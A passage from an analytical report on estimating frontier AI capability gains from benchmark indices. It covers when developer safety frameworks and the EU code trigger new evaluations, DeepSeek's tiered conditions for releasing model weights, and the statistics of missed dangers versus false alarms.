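A related problem is that the intervals for domain indices based on few benchmarks may be too narrow. Epoch calculates its intervals partly by repeatedly sampling from a model's own results, with replacement, and re-estimating the model's ability each time. It requires only two benchmarks for a domain index. With two, half of the samples contain just one of the benchmarks, counted twice, and no sample covers skills that both benchmarks miss.

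### When a model jumps

The calculation also assumes that Heron 3 deviates from its general index about as much as earlier models did. Mythos Preview's lead in cyber ability in April 2026 is a reason not to rely on this. Its residual of five or six months equaled about 6 or 7 index points. If earlier models had typically deviated by only 2 points, the chance of a 7-point lead under a normal distribution would be about one in 4,000.

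One remedy is to allow for a jump in advance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Heron 3 is an unusual model, whose cyber ability typically differs from the prediction by 12 points instead of 4. Before the cyber test, this only lowers the probability in the comparison with Crane from 66% to 65%. But the chance that Heron 3 reaches a much higher level, such as 172, triples from 0.8% to 2.4%. Allowing for a jump therefore matters most for levels of ability that seem safely out of reach.

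A direct test can reveal a jump in capability, but the weighted average may hide part of it. If Heron 3's test result had been 176, the average would have been 169.8. The prediction and the test would have been 16 points apart, which is 2.5 times the typical gap of √(5² + 4²) = 6.4. An analyst should not just average two figures that disagree this much. Either the model's capability has jumped or something is wrong with the test, such as leaked questions. A second test with private questions would help to show which.

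### Rules that trigger new tests

Only developers can order a full evaluation, and many have said when they will. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, the first from September 2023. Three of these policies and the EU's code of practice have quite different rules.

| Framework | When a new assessment is due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | when a model is notably more capable than the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, for example after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of further training and elicitation |
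| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | when a system substantially advances the capability frontier, or an update brings an unexpectedly significant gain |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 (2025) | regularly for its most powerful models, and when one may have made an exceptional gain |
| EU code of practice (2025) | before a model goes on the EU market, with lighter tests during development and an update when a material change undermines the earlier assessment |

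Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's rule was the only one with numbers, but in February 2026 the company replaced that version with one built around regular risk reports. The EU code has influenced companies outside the EU. xAI follows the code's safety chapter in the June 2026 version of its framework, and METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that fits the code and includes a section on updating a model's report.

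A small gain might not trigger any of these rules, which is reasonable if small gains don't add up unnoticed. Suppose a developer runs its full tests only after a gain of 5 index points, and each new model gains 3. It will never run them if it compares each model with its immediate predecessor, but it will run them at every second release if it compares each model with the last one it fully tested. Anthropic's old rule used the last fully tested model, and its six-month limit corresponded to about 7 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

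Because a small gain matters more near a dangerous level, Google DeepMind used an alert threshold to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the Heron example, if the developer tests every six months, ability rises by about 7 points between tests. To keep the chance of an unnoticed crossing at 5%, the developer would have to raise an alert once its estimate came within about 15 points (7 + 1.645 × 5) of the critical level. With a direct test and a standard deviation of 3.1, it could wait until the estimate was within about 12 points, so better tests let a developer safely ignore more small gains.

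The EU code also sets lighter requirements for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. The margin is essential because if two equally good models took five independent tests, the new one would score higher on at least one of them about 97% of the time by chance. But if the margin is too wide, a real gain can be mistaken for noise.

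### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing a model

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic-risk policy, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*, in the transparency section of its website. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the main conditions.

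| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model on comparable benchmarks | allowed after the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | analysis against "red lines", strict mitigations, tests without safeguards, explicit approval, and consideration of a staged release |
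| L3 | at or above the global frontier | DeepSeek withholds the weights unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

DeepSeek has not promised to withhold every model that matches the world's best. It can still release an L3 model if it is satisfied with the margin, and neither account gives a minimum figure. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve any release of weights for models at L2 or above. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, model and other teams, and outside experts are invited when necessary. According to 刘, when DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters used on its own service, because those filters don't come with the weights.

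To predict which tier a model will fall into, outsiders need to know which model leads in each area and how it scores on the same tests with its safeguards off. DeepSeek has much the same difficulty getting this information, since its American competitors are unlikely to switch off their filters for it and some of their strongest models are not on general sale. If DeepSeek underestimates the frontier for this reason, it will put its own model in too high a tier, which is the more cautious mistake. Poor elicitation of its own model has the opposite effect, making the tier too low. Noise can also put a model in the wrong tier. If a model is really 3 index points better than the strongest open-weight one, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 4, it will appear weaker, and so land in L1, about 23% of the time.

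L3 is more likely because a model can qualify for it in any of four areas. If a model has a 20% chance of reaching the frontier in each area, its chance of reaching it in at least one is 59% when the areas are independent and 20% when it always reaches the frontier in all four or none. With errors like Heron 3's, some of which come from the shared general index, the chance is about 49%.

Under a relative rule, a model's risk level can fall without the model becoming any safer. For example, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 becomes L1 when another company releases a stronger open-weight model. The rationale is that a model adds little danger if it is weaker than one anyone can already download. But several companies with the same rule could raise the capabilities of freely available models step by step, each citing the others' releases. The red lines could prevent this if they are fixed,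 but DeepSeek requires an analysis against them only from L2 upwards.

### Missing a gain or raising a false alarm

Any rule for acting on an uncertain estimate will miss some dangerous models and raise some false alarms. If five of 100 releases include a dangerous gain, a quick check that detects 80% of dangerous gains and wrongly flags 20% of the other models will catch four dangerous models, miss one and raise 19 false alarms. Only four of its 23 alarms, or 17%, will be correct. A stricter check would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous models.

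How to balance the errors depends on how bad each one is. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above F / (F + M). If missing a dangerous gain is 50 times as bad as running an unnecessary full evaluation, a developer should run the evaluation whenever the probability is above about 2%. For Heron 3 and the level of 172, the ordinary calculation gives 0.8%, which is too low to justify a full evaluation, but the calculation that allows for jumps gives 2.4%, which is high enough.

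A developer should require a higher probability of danger before withholding a model, because a false alarm then does much more harm. Customers lose a useful product, and so do defenders if the model is good at finding software flaws. Developers do accept some delay. According to 刘, Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. If releasing a dangerous model is three times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the developer should withhold the model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 25%.

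The same estimate can justify different decisions for different kinds of release. A miss does less harm with a closed model, because the company can still tighten its filters. If a miss with downloadable weights is ten times as bad as a false alarm, rather than three times as bad, the threshold for withholding them falls from 25% to 9%. A model with a 15% chance of being dangerous should then be available through the company's own service, but not as a download.
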